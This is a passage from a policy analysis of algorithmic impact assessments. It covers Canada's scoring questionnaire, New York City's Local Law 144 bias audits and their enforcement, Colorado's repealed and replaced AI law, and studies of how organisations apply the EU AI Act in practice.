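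That reply explains part of the gap, but outsiders can't tell how much. Das and colleagues found that 86% of the registered systems are for internal use, but some of these may still fall under the directive. A tool that only officers see can influence whom they refuse, and since 2023 the directive has also covered decisions about the government's own staff. Das and colleagues list fields for each system's vendor, data sources and status, but none for whether the directive applies. As with New York City's rules on hiring tools, someone who finds no published document cannot tell whether the organisation broke the rule or fell outside it.

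The register may also omit some systems. The Government of Canada calls it an early version and compiled it from existing sources, including the assessments themselves, requests for information and answers to questions in Parliament. A system that nobody had assessed or asked about could easily be missing. Adding a field for the directive to the register, with a link to the assessment or a sentence on why none is needed, would take little work and would let people calculate a compliance rate.

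### What the reviews found, and what changed

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* found problems with the directive's scope, peer review and the timing of publication. According to a summary by the Secretariat, stakeholders in the consultation asked for stronger oversight, a public register, and assessments that were better and easier to find.

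The Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023) explains several changes made in April 2023. Departments must now publish the assessment and the peer review findings before they launch a system. The directive now also covers internal matters such as hiring and security screening, and its rules on bias testing are stricter. The public register did not appear until 2025.

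The questionnaire has also grown, from about 60 questions in early 2021 to 85 in the 2024 version of Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* and 106 now. The answers have improved too, according to the World Privacy Forum. IT staff completed many of the early assessments themselves, and later teams brought in other specialists.

A longer questionnaire does not necessarily reveal more about what people experience. Das, Ahmed and colleagues studied a system that sorts visitor visa applications by risk, comparing its assessment and peer review with applicants' discussions on Reddit. The official documents emphasise transparency and limited impacts. On Reddit, applicants compared their cases to try to work out the criteria, and described waiting and uncertainty as harms in themselves. The assessment hardly captures these harms.

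The study can't show how much of the waiting the sorting system caused, and people who post on Reddit don't represent all applicants. It is still good evidence that the questionnaire leaves out the effects of delay. If a refused student loses a university place because the answer came in October, the delay is an effect of the process even if the decision was right. The form already gives credit for consultation, which could reveal such effects.

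### For and against a score

A numerical score takes little time to produce, and a minister or journalist can see at once that a department rates its visa system as riskier than its payroll assistant. *In Praise of the Canadian Algorithmic Impact Assessment framework* (Darbyshire, 2022) recommends the Canadian approach as one that others can learn from. The best feature of the Canadian approach is probably that the score determines a department's duties, a link that Article 27 of the AI Act lacks. A Canadian department whose system reaches Level III, for example, must find a reviewer and keep a person in charge of the final decision.

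However, adding up the scores can hide a serious harm. In the grant example, the model's failures in remote areas raised the published percentage only from 53 to 55, although for a disabled applicant there, a failure may mean not being able to leave the house. A reader has to find the answer that records these failures among more than a hundred others. The European methods that rate each right separately and never average the ratings avoid this problem.

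The weights make this problem worse, because the questions about impact carry at most 52 points, fewer than the questions about data. A system that got the maximum for impact and for the type of decision, and nothing elsewhere, would score 60 points, or 36%. That would put it at Level II, where no person has to be involved. Severe effects on people are therefore not enough on their own to trigger the stricter duties, though a system that can ruin someone's life will usually also pick up points for using personal data.

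Teams can also choose their answers to get the result they want. The World Privacy Forum warns about the risks of numerical scores and notes that the Canadian process, like similar tools in Dubai and Ghana, relies on self-assessment. A manager who wants to avoid a Level III approval can tell which answers to change. Some questions are about plans as well as facts. *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023), a classroom study of three such forms, describes a question about whether the team intends to complete a separate privacy assessment.

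The rule for unknown answers is harder to defend. The Secretariat tells teams to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer. This is strict on mitigation questions, since a team gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm, but it seems to reward ignorance on risk questions. A team that never tested its model on applicants in remote areas could get a lower risk score than one that did and found a problem.

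Defenders can reply that others can check the team's answers. The team must be ready to supply evidence, and when it completes the form a second time, it should replace plans with facts. Peer reviewers using the Government of Canada's *Complete the review checklist* consider whether the documents support the answers and whether any discrepancy would mean a different level. Publication also lets outsiders such as Das and colleagues examine the result. Verbal ratings would be harder to check, as noted for FRIAct.

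This is a strong reply for Levels II to IV, but it fails for Level I. According to the Government of Canada's guide to peer review (2025), only projects at Levels II to IV must undergo it. A team that understates its risks enough to reach Level I therefore also avoids the review that might have caught the understatement. The Secretariat, which oversees compliance, could close much of this gap by sending a random sample of Level I assessments to reviewers each year.

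Two changes could improve the scoring without slowing it down. An answer that reports severe and irreversible harm could place a system at Level III regardless of its total score, and an unknown risk could count as a high one. More projects would then need a reviewer and a human decision-maker, which would annoy departments with harmless systems and poor records. In its *3rd review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat left scoring for later, along with the environmental impact of automated systems, and the 2026 version of the questionnaire still adds up all the scores.

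## New York City's bias audits and Colorado's impact assessments

Canadian departments score their own systems, whereas New York City requires employers to get an independent audit of certain hiring tools every year. Employers must publish the results, so researchers have been able to search for and count the audits. Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that required impact assessments similar to those in the AI Act, but repealed it in 2026 before it took effect.

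### Whom Local Law 144 covers

The New York City Council passed Local Law 144 in November 2021, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing it in July 2023. The law applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen job applicants or employees seeking promotion. It mainly covers jobs at an office in the city and remote jobs attached to such an office. The law does not cover a company that uses software only to search a CV database for people to contact, because those people have not applied.

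The tool must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the rules reprinted in City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), this means that the employer does one of three things:

- relies on the tool's output alone;
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion;
- uses the output to overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

An employer that gives a tool's score 40% of the weight and a recruiter's rating 60% needs no audit. If it swaps the weights, it needs one, although the software is the same. The employer decides for itself whether it needs an audit and does not have to report that decision to anyone.

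The employer is responsible for having the tool audited, even if it bought the tool from a vendor. A vendor may commission an audit for its customers to use, but the city does not hold the vendor responsible if no audit is done.

### What the auditor calculates and the employer publishes

The auditor must not have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. The city does not approve or list auditors.

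For a tool that selects applicants, the auditor makes two calculations for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of these, such as Hispanic women:

> Selection rate = people selected / people who applied
>
> Impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most selected group

The figures must come from real use of the tool, by this employer or others. If there are too few real cases, the auditor may use test data but must explain where the data came from. Nobody may guess an applicant's race or sex from a name.

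Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary on the jobs pages of its website. The summary includes the audit's date and data source, the number of applicants, the rates and ratios for each group, and the number of people whose sex or race is unknown. The employer must also tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days in advance. The notice must include instructions for requesting another selection process, but the employer does not have to offer one.

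The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. The law does not require an employer to repair or stop using a tool with a bad audit result, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

### The impact ratio and what it leaves out

In this invented example, a tool selects applicants for interview:

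| Group | Applied | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 400 | 120 | 30% | 1.00 |
| Women | 300 | 72 | 24% | 0.80 |

The women's ratio is 24 / 30 = 0.80. US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 doesn't mention the rule, but employers and auditors know it well. If the tool had selected one fewer woman, the ratio would have been 0.79.

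Suppose another 60 applicants did not state their sex. The audit reports their number but leaves them out of the calculation. If all 60 were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 72 / 360 = 20% and their ratio 0.67. If the tool selected them all, the ratio would be 1.22.

The ratio also doesn't reflect applicants' qualifications. A tool that picked the 72 least qualified women and the 120 best qualified men would get the same 0.80. The invented credit-scoring company avoided this problem by comparing only borrowers who had repaid their loans, but employers rarely learn how the people they rejected would have performed.

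A high ratio can hide a large difference in rejection rates. If 90% of men and 81% of women advance, the ratio is 0.90, but the tool rejects women almost twice as often as men (19% against 10%).

In small groups, one person can change the result. In the city's example, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American or Alaska Native women, for a ratio of 0.79. If it selected one more, the ratio would be 0.90. The auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This avoids meaningless figures but often leaves the smallest minorities with no figure. The required audit does not cover age or disability.

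For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), who work for Holistic AI, a company that sells bias audits, argue in *Local Law 144* that this cannot reliably detect bias because it ignores differences elsewhere in the range. Simple arithmetic is enough to check their point. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, so the ratio between the two shares is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 18 of those are men, women are one-ninth as likely as men to get an interview.

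*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules also do not specify whether the auditor examines the tool alone or the whole hiring process. In the last example, auditing the interviews would have revealed a problem that auditing the scores missed.

### The search of 391 employers' websites

In autumn 2023, 155 Cornell University students looked for audits and notices as a job seeker might. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues drew a random sample of 391 employers from a list made up mostly of companies that had hired Cornell graduates, plus some leading internship providers. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages, but did not submit applications. The researchers then checked every document and emailed the employers to ask whether the search had missed anything, which produced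 two more audits.

| Employers | Number | Audit found | Notice found |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had published both. It is tempting to conclude that 95% broke the law, but the study does not support that figure. Wright and colleagues list seven possible reasons for a missing document, and some of them are lawful:

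| Possible reason | Breach? |
|---|---|
| The employer does not use such a tool | No |
| It uses one but has not heard of the law | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
| It has decided that the law does not cover its tool | Only if it is wrong |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it already uses the tool |
| It has an audit but has decided not to publish it | Yes, if it uses the tool |
| It sends its notices by post or email | No, but this explains only a missing notice |
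| It has put the documents somewhere hard to find | Probably, because the rules require a clear and conspicuous place |

An outsider can count the employers that comply with the law but not those that do not, a situation called "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered the emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in the city. That might protect applicants from a biased tool, but nobody knows whether the recruiters who replaced it are fairer.

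The count is a poor estimate for the whole city because the sample leans towards professional jobs, the search took place only a few months after enforcement began, and employers may have sent notices that the students could not see without applying. It is a more convincing test of whether the documents reach job seekers, because students trained in what to look for usually failed to find them. None of the published audits explained its figures well enough to help an applicant decide whether to apply.

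### What later audits contained

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues searched for more than a year and collected 116 audits published up to November 2024, in reports from 31 employers and vendors. In 53% of the audits, at least one group had an impact ratio below 0.8. The Cornell study had found only nine such ratios among 386. Much of the difference arises because one study counted audits and the other counted ratios. A single audit can contain more than 20 ratios, and one low ratio is enough to put it in the 53%.

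Missing data make even the better results uncertain. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues recalculated the ratios as in the example with 60 unknown applicants, and found that 70% could be below 0.8 if all the unknown applicants belonged to one group, which is unlikely. When they assumed that the unknown applicants resembled the known ones, the share fell to 28%.

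Most audits used data from real applicants, but some of the test data were useless. One audit gave invented applicants random scores, so its results do not show how the tool treats real ones. Others pooled data from several employers and did not include the share that came from the employer that posted the audit. A company that interviews only the top 5% of its applicants could therefore publish figures that come mostly from companies that interview half of theirs.

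### What the auditors experienced

Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 17 auditors and other experts between July 2023 and January 2024. Getting the data was a common problem. The employer has the legal duty, but the vendor often holds the records and may refuse to share them, citing trade secrets or confidentiality agreements. One auditor described having to be "kind of aggressive" with a vendor. Employers can reduce this problem by writing auditor access into the purchase contract. The vendor's engineers would then know from the start to log each applicant's result, the tool's version and whether the applicant advanced, and to make sure these records can be linked to the sex and race that applicants report.

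Some clients had no demographic data and thought this made bias impossible. One assumed that half its applicants were women because half the population is. Auditors said that colleagues in the field still inferred race and sex from names, despite the ban. The rules on choosing data are so loose that, according to one auditor, someone acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results".

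The interviewees disagreed on what an auditor should do. Some only checked the figures, while others also advised clients on how to reduce bias. An auditor who gives such advice may have to judge its effects a year later. Several interviewees had seen audits make companies write down how their tools worked and give staff a reason to discuss them, a benefit that can't be measured by counting websites.

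Groves and colleagues attribute the low number of audits partly to lobbying. In public comments on the rules, vendors and hiring platforms argued that the law was too broad and burdensome, and industry wanted to keep the "substantially assist" test. Civil society groups asked the city to drop the test because employers could use it to declare themselves exempt. The city kept it. The 23 replies to the Cornell emails are consistent with the groups' prediction, although some of those employers may really have been exempt.

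The risk of a discrimination lawsuit gives employers another reason not to publish their audits. Wright and colleagues report that several auditors had clients that paid for an audit and then did not post it. The maximum fine for one violation a day is about $547,500 a year, and a lawsuit can cost far more. A lawyer might reasonably tell a client that publishing an impact ratio of 0.6 is riskier than facing the fine.

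### The State Comptroller's audit of the city

In December 2025, after an audit covering July 2023 to June 2025, the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city had checked the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations.

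Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city took the 32 names from Cornell and American Civil Liberties Union lists of companies with published audits. The 17 potential violations therefore come from companies that had at least tried to comply. Neither figure shows how many employers without a published audit should have had one.

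The city relied mainly on complaints but received only two in two years, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a blog post by an IT company. The Comptroller's staff tested the city's hotline, and 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department. Repairing the hotline will help only a little, because applicants who have received no notice cannot know that a tool was involved.

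The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. The first claim is weak, since an agency that relies on complaints will see little evidence of violations that nobody reports. The department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including those for better checks of audits and for demonstrations of the tools. It declined to look for possible violations beyond complaints or to research why it received so few complaints.

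Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, whereas the Comptroller found, in Timko and Schmidt's summary, that the law allows proactive enforcement. The law's text supports the Comptroller's reading, because it lets the city's lawyers bring any appropriate action and does not require a complaint first. But it contains no explicit power to demand an employer's internal records. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI, a consultancy that sells bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement.

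The city may now have more people to do the work, since WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has more money and staff, and a more aggressive commissioner, Sam Levine. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees. None of this changes who decides whether Local Law 144 covers a tool.

### Colorado's 2024 law and its likeness to the AI Act

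Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, Senate Bill 24-205, became law in May 2024. Like the European AI Act, it distinguished developers from deployers and focused on "high-risk" systems, such as those for hiring, lending, housing and healthcare. It required both developers and deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination.

Developers would have had to give deployers documentation on:

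- foreseeable uses, and known harmful or inappropriate ones;
- the type of data used for training;
- known limitations, including risks of discrimination;
- how they had tested the system and reduced those risks;
- how to use and monitor the system.

The documentation also had to contain what the deployer needed for its own impact assessment. Much of this resembles the instructions for use under Article 13 of the AI Act, so a vendor selling in both places could have reused a good part of its work.

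A deployer would have had to assess each system at least once a year and within 90 days of a substantial modification. The assessment would have covered the system's purpose and context, its risks of discrimination and the measures against them, its data, performance metrics and monitoring after launch. The deployer would have had to keep the assessment and show it to the state's attorney general on request, but would not have had to publish it.

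Colorado's assessment requirement went further than Article 27 of the AI Act in one respect. A supermarket chain that uses AI to sort CVs needs no fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) in Europe, but would have needed an assessment every year in Colorado. Colorado's assessment was narrower, however, concentrating on discrimination and leaving out rights such as privacy and an effective remedy. Developers and deployers that followed the law would also have been presumed to have used reasonable care, though the attorney general could have rebutted this. The presumption was a little like the European presumption of conformity, but companies would not have had to wait for a harmonised standard to benefit from it.

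### Delay, repeal and replacement

None of these duties ever took effect. The legislature first postponed the starting date from February to 30 June 2026, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. The AI company xAI challenged the law in court, and a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026 (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). On 14 May, Governor Jared Polis signed Senate Bill 26-189, which repealed the 2024 act and replaced it with a narrower law.

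Colorado's new law covers "automated decision-making technology" that materially influences a consequential decision about a person. According to Morrison Foerster (2026), the main duties removed were risk programmes, impact assessments and reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The Taiwanese news report *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026) has the fullest list of the duties that remain.

| | 2024 law, never applied | 2026 law, from 1 January 2027 |
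|---|---|---|
| Developer's documentation | Uses, data, limitations, tests, discrimination risks | Intended uses, categories of training data, limitations, instructions |
| Deployer's impact assessment | Every year and after substantial modifications | None |
| Duty of reasonable care against discrimination | Yes | No |
| Deployer's records | Impact assessments | Records of compliance |
| After an adverse decision | Reasons, correction of data, appeal | Explanation within 30 days, correction of data, human review |
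| Enforcement | Attorney general | Attorney general, with 60 days to correct most violations until 2030 |

*Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (Levi and Ghaemmaghami, 2026) reports that industry and the federal government had complained that the old law was too prescriptive. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) connects the repeal with a wider worry about overregulation, and mentions the EU's delay and the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws. The European example supports only part of Colorado's decision, because the EU postponed its impact assessments, while Colorado abolished its own.

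The dispute has since moved to the attorney general's rules for the new law. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce about the October 2026 draft, Crenshaw (2026) asks for at least twelve months to comply once the rules are final, or a grace period or staged deadlines. The attorney general had promised only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", and Crenshaw objects that businesses cannot plan around a non-binding promise. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports similar pressure from technology and banking groups, which also fear conflicts with existing laws. By contrast, the privacy organisation EPIC and two consumer and children's groups asked for stronger rules.

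In May 2026, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that xAI's lawsuit could delay the new law. On 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) described the law as still due to start on 1 January 2027.

The narrower law has an advantage for someone who has been refused a job or a loan. An explanation might show that the company used an old address or confused two people with the same name, and the person can then ask for a correction. An annual assessment in the company's files would not have told them about the mistake.

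But individual explanations rarely reveal discrimination. Suppose a tool rejects 19% of women and 10% of men, mostly because of gaps in their employment. Each rejected woman can receive an accurate explanation of her own case without learning that the tool rejects women almost twice as often as men. Discovering this requires comparing the groups, which Colorado no longer requires deployers to do. The state could have addressed much of the complaint about burden by keeping a short annual test for discrimination and dropping the rest of the old paperwork.

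### Coverage, readers and inspectors

Colorado's new test for coverage is harder to avoid than New York's. If a tool counts for 40% of an applicant's score and the recruiter for 60%, Local Law 144 does not cover the tool. Colorado's law very probably would, because it covers any output that is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. In both places, however, companies apply the test themselves, and a company that decides it is exempt usually leaves no record of that decision. New York could make these decisions checkable by requiring every employer that scores applicants with software to publish a sentence stating whether the law covers the tool and why.

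The AI Act requires providers to register listed systems that they judge not to be high-risk, but deployers that decide Article 27 does not apply to them have no matching duty. If a private clinic submits no FRIA, the authority will not know whether the clinic forgot, uses no such system or believes it provides no public service. The missing field in Canada's public register causes the same problem.

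Deciding who can read an audit or assessment involves a trade-off. In New York, publication let researchers discover the random test data and missing applicants, but it also gave employers a reason to hide poor results. Colorado's 2024 assessments would have gone only to the attorney general, and only on request. That might have made companies more candid, but most of the documents would have gone unread. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers send every audit to the enforcing agency, which would publish them all in one place. This would stop employers from quietly replacing or deleting an audit, but the agency could not catch an employer that never files one unless it also knew which employers were supposed to file.

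Someone has to be paid to look for missing documents. New York's department could choose 50 large employers without a published audit, ask each what software it uses to screen applicants, and request a demonstration where the answer is unclear. This would cost far less than inspecting every employer and would produce the first useful estimate of non-compliance. Colorado will need similar checks from January, when its new law will be enforceable only by the attorney general. A company caught breaking that law will usually have 60 days to comply, so it has little to lose by waiting unless it expects someone to check.

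## What developers and users of high-risk AI do in practice

The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) asked people who build and use AI in sensitive areas how they look for harm, which published audits reveal little about. None of the providers and deployers it interviewed assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way, according to FRA's *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

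### The FRA interviews

FRA held 38 interviews between summer 2024 and early 2025 about systems in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. Eleven interviewees worked for providers, ten for deployers and five for organisations that were both. The other twelve were experts, such as academics and staff of human rights bodies. The Act's high-risk duties did not yet apply, so the answers describe practice before those duties took effect and cannot show whether anyone breached them.

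Most organisations did assess data protection, technical performance, or business and legal risks. They were also more aware of discrimination than those FRA had interviewed for a similar report in 2020. But few other rights came up, and in every area the interviewees overlooked at least one that the systems could affect:

| Area | Interviews | One of the systems | Right that nobody named |
|---|---|---|---|
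| Asylum | 10 | Judges from an applicant's speech where they come from | Liberty |
| Education | 6 | Assesses young children's reading | Education |
| Employment | 7 | Ranks job applicants | Choosing an occupation and engaging in work |
| Law enforcement | 6 | Estimates whether a complaint to the police is false | Presumption of innocence and right of defence |
| Public benefits | 9 | Classifies health data for social insurance claims | Social security and social assistance |

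Several people in education realised that the reading software could misjudge a child, but they didn't connect this harm to a right. A team that sees a wrong score only as an accuracy problem will compare the software's error rate with a target. If it also considers the right to education, it has to find out what the school does with the score and how long a mistake can affect the child. One deployer told parents in a letter that the software's analyses were "completely objective", and parents had no formal way to complain about a result.

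A provider of dialect-recognition software for asylum cases saw no risk to the right to asylum, but then said that the software's evidence might influence the decision. An expert warned that if the software fails to recognise a dialect, officials will presume that the applicant is lying.

In law enforcement, the only provider and one of the two deployers knew of no particular risks to rights. The other deployer used a system that predicts prisoners' behaviour, and said two audits had found no bias in the system's variables. But an expert told FRA that the system appears to give Roma prisoners systematically higher risk scores. Both statements could be true, because an audit of the variables can easily miss an ethnic difference in scores if ethnicity is not one of the variables.

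Interviews are useful for learning how people reason about a risk and which risks they don't think of, but they are a poor way to measure how common a practice is. FRA promised anonymity, so outsiders cannot check the answers against a system's documentation. FRA found no structured assessments among the 26 providers and deployers, but even with a random sample of that size, this result would be compatible with about one organisation in ten doing them. The sample was not random, and some interviewees discussed the same system. However, people who agree to talk to a rights agency probably care more about rights than those who decline, so practice elsewhere is unlikely to be much better.

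Some organisations have gone further than FRA found in its sample. *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments* (2026) reports that a few of the privacy professionals interviewed had carried out a FRIA, at least two of them using the Dutch government's method.

### Human oversight and other remedies

FRA's interviewees mentioned many ways to reduce risks, including removing personal data, testing for bias, commissioning outside audits and training staff. They relied heavily on human oversight. In most cases FRA could not establish why an organisation had chosen a measure, or whether anyone had tested it.

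An interviewee whose organisation builds and uses an AI system for social insurance claims said that a person officially makes the decision, but perhaps "just presses the button" and accepts the AI's suggestion. FRA concludes that human oversight cannot be the only safeguard, because staff may trust the output too much and have biases of their own.

One organisation deliberately accepted more false alarms, apparently to stop staff from assuming that every alert was correct. Others had the software mark doubtful results for manual review. A deployer could check whether such measures work by adding cases with known errors and counting how many errors staff catch.

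Interviewees in recruitment had the most experience with bias. One deployer removed applicants' addresses, which can reveal social class, and used the distance to the workplace instead. This only partly solves the problem, because distance may still distinguish applicants in a wealthy centre from those in poorer suburbs. An expert described a better test, which is to try to predict an applicant's gender from the remaining data. If the prediction succeeds, the data still contain proxies for gender. The same expert warned that correcting one bias can worsen another, such as bias against women from a migrant background.

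### Systems declared not high-risk

Under Article 6(3), providers decide for themselves whether a system with a listed use is exempt from the high-risk rules. FRA calls this exemption the "filter" and found that people disagreed about it even when discussing the same system. The provider of a reading assessment thought its software was exempt because it performed a narrow procedural task within a larger system. Two other interviewees gave reasons that are not in the Act. One argued that a system was not high-risk because it processed no personal data, and the other because existing safeguards had ruled out any risk.

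The exemption also does not apply to a system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate characteristics such as their behaviour or health. Software that assesses an individual child's reading may well do this, so its provider would need a better argument than that the task is small.

FRA is particularly worried about tasks that count as "preparatory". A provider could call a language test for asylum seekers preparatory because an official makes the decision later, but a wrong result may decide the case if nobody corrects it. The public could not check the provider's reasoning, because under the 2024 Act, entries for asylum, migration and policing are visible only to authorities, and providers in these areas do not have to register their reasons. FRA wants the Commission to define the exemption narrowly, monitor its use and delete conditions that providers interpret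 too broadly.

The exemption is sensible, because a program that only sorts uploaded certificates into folders hardly needs a full risk file. FRA's interviews are evidence of confusion rather than abuse, since no provider had yet had to register a decision. But wrongly exempting a system is an unusually serious mistake, because the provider also skips the risk management that might have exposed it.

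Some companies may try to avoid the Act altogether. A recruitment provider told FRA that the definition of an AI system pushes people to say they only use "regression tools", which are simpler statistical models. These models can also discriminate, so FRA recommends interpreting the definition broadly.

### What engineers find unclear

Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026), in *Self-Service or Not?*, observed how engineers and managers apply the same rules. They built a web tool that works out a system's risk category from the user's answers to a questionnaire. Eleven employees of a company with more than 100,000 staff tried it on their own projects while the researchers watched, and another 67 then used it alone.

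The observed group struggled with the terms "AI system" and "safety component". EU machinery law defines a safety component differently from the AI Act, so an experienced machine builder can misclassify a system without noticing. Participants also had to know whether any of 20 product laws covered their system and required an outside check. Of the 21 people in the larger group who reported difficulties with particular questions, nine named the question about these laws.

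Several participants also misread the questions about banned practices. They imagined how someone might misuse the system, but the questions were about its intended use. The confusion is understandable, because Article 9 requires providers to consider foreseeable misuse when they assess risks.

Five of the ten people in the observed group who answered a follow-up questionnaire felt confident using the tool without help. In the larger group, only six people opened an expert's contact details, but participants rated access to an expert more highly than any other kind of help. Schnitzer and colleagues focused on confidence and the use of help and did not measure accuracy, so a machine builder who confidently applied the wrong definition would have counted as a success.

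Lawyers and engineers also expect different things from an explanation. "Explainable AI" usually means techniques that show which inputs influenced an output. A participant in *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025), a study of AI in the public sector, said that this "does not fit into the justification of legal decisions". For example, an engineer might show that a short employment history took 12 points off a credit score, but a judge would want to know whether the bank was entitled to count it.

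Another participant found it very hard to choose a level of abstraction that was neither too detailed nor too vague. The invented requirement about career breaks says that a break may lose an applicant a place in at most 20 of 1,000 test pairs. This is roughly the right level, because an engineer can test the requirement and a lawyer can judge whether 20 is too many.

Better cooperation takes time that few organisations have set aside. *From Obligation to Specification* (2026) surveyed 15 people about turning the Act into software requirements. They considered the Act very important, but most of their organisations were at an early stage and relied on manual checklists. Seven of the 15 (47%) reported spending less than ten hours a month on the AI Act, the GDPR and similar duties.

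### Who does the work

In many companies nobody is clearly responsible for impact assessment. Industry interviews in *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) describe companies that deal with AI risks only once a problem arises and rely on suppliers' claims of compliance without checking them. In some large organisations the legal department reviews each proposed use of AI, according to *Enterprise Architecture as a Dynamic Capability for Scalable and Sustainable Generative AI* (2025). But other departments first have to recognise that a tool contains AI, which one interviewee called "much more complex than GDPR".

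Privacy teams are an obvious choice to carry out the FRIA because they already do data protection impact assessments. But one privacy professional worried that assessing other rights could mean "invading some other team's scope". A FRIA on a hiring tool needs people who know recruitment, employment law and the software, so a company has to give someone the authority to ask all three departments for answers.

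In *Engaged AI Governance*, Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026) studied a start-up that makes AI for training and guiding industrial workers. Its products are not high-risk, but management wanted to prepare. Jarvers, who is the company's AI governance officer, extracted 14 requirements from the Act. In November 2025, seven developers and a product owner discussed how to meet them for 90 minutes, the most time management would pay for. They then placed each requirement on a chart of impact against effort.

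| Requirement | Impact | Effort | The developers' reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging | High | High | Logs also help them trace errors that customers report |
| Telling users they are dealing with AI | High | Low | The product already did this |
| Technical documentation | Low | High | Its value beyond compliance is "negligible" |
| Formal risk management | Low | High | They already look for risks while testing; the formal process serves auditors |
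| Data governance | Low | High | They train no models of their own and were unsure what applied to them |

The workshop changed some attitudes, and one participant wrote afterwards that governance seemed less like "a necessary evil". But seven of the eight still agreed that it competes with product quality for time and resources. Their answer is more believable because the colleague running the workshop was responsible for governance, which may have discouraged criticism. The company held an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, yet one task on the resulting list was to tell the team about the risk management process it already had under that standard.

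The low rating for risk management is the most worrying result. The developers valued requirements that helped users or themselves, and took less interest in those that seemed to help auditors. At a credit-scoring company, the user is a loan officer, so the loan applicant would not belong to any of these groups. Risk management under Article 9 is largely meant to benefit applicants, but developers who never meet them could easily mistake it for paperwork.

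Making compliance part of ordinary work reduces the burden somewhat. The start-up turned its list into tickets in the software it already used to plan development. Cariad, which develops car software, added the Act's requirements to its "Level of Done" for machine learning projects, according to *Operationalizing the EU AI Act in Agile Software Development* (2026). Teams use a list like this to decide when work is finished, so they see the legal tasks before release.

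### How a company and academics built HEAT

Hollanek, Vignali and colleagues (2025) describe the development of HEAT, the toolkit for providers that draws on feminist ethics, in *A Toolkit for Compliance, a Toolkit for Justice*. An Italian AI company with regional public funding for a free compliance tool contacted researchers in Britain in late 2022. The two teams met online every week for a year and a half and held two two-day workshops. One researcher listed every topic and task in the Act, and the group then organised them and tested early designs on paper and on screen. An advisory board with experts in fields such as privacy law, machine learning and disability commented during the work.

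The company's staff had seen checklists fail because compliance experts often write them in language that other departments cannot interpret, which leads development teams to skip or underestimate important decisions. Hollanek and colleagues therefore designed HEAT mainly for product managers, who work with several departments and can give each task to the right person. The toolkit is a web application that also produces a PDF record. Hollanek and colleagues also concluded that hiring a single ethics consultant is not enough, because the necessary knowledge emerges when people with different views of a system talk.

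HEAT goes beyond the law in several places. It helps providers set up ways for affected people to complain, whereas Article 27 requires only certain deployers to describe their complaint arrangements. Hollanek and colleagues also want teams to consider how a system shifts power, as well as whether it is biased. They give examples of harms that are often missed when teams talk only about "bias", including hiring tools whose makers claim to remove race and gender from a candidate's profile. An employer that believes such a claim may stop checking for discrimination.

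The project is a good model for building a tool that companies might use. But both partners already shared the same values, and the company had asked for the tool. A harder test would be to give it to a product manager who has already promised the system to a customer and then has to justify using AI at all.

### Experiments with templates, checkers and language models

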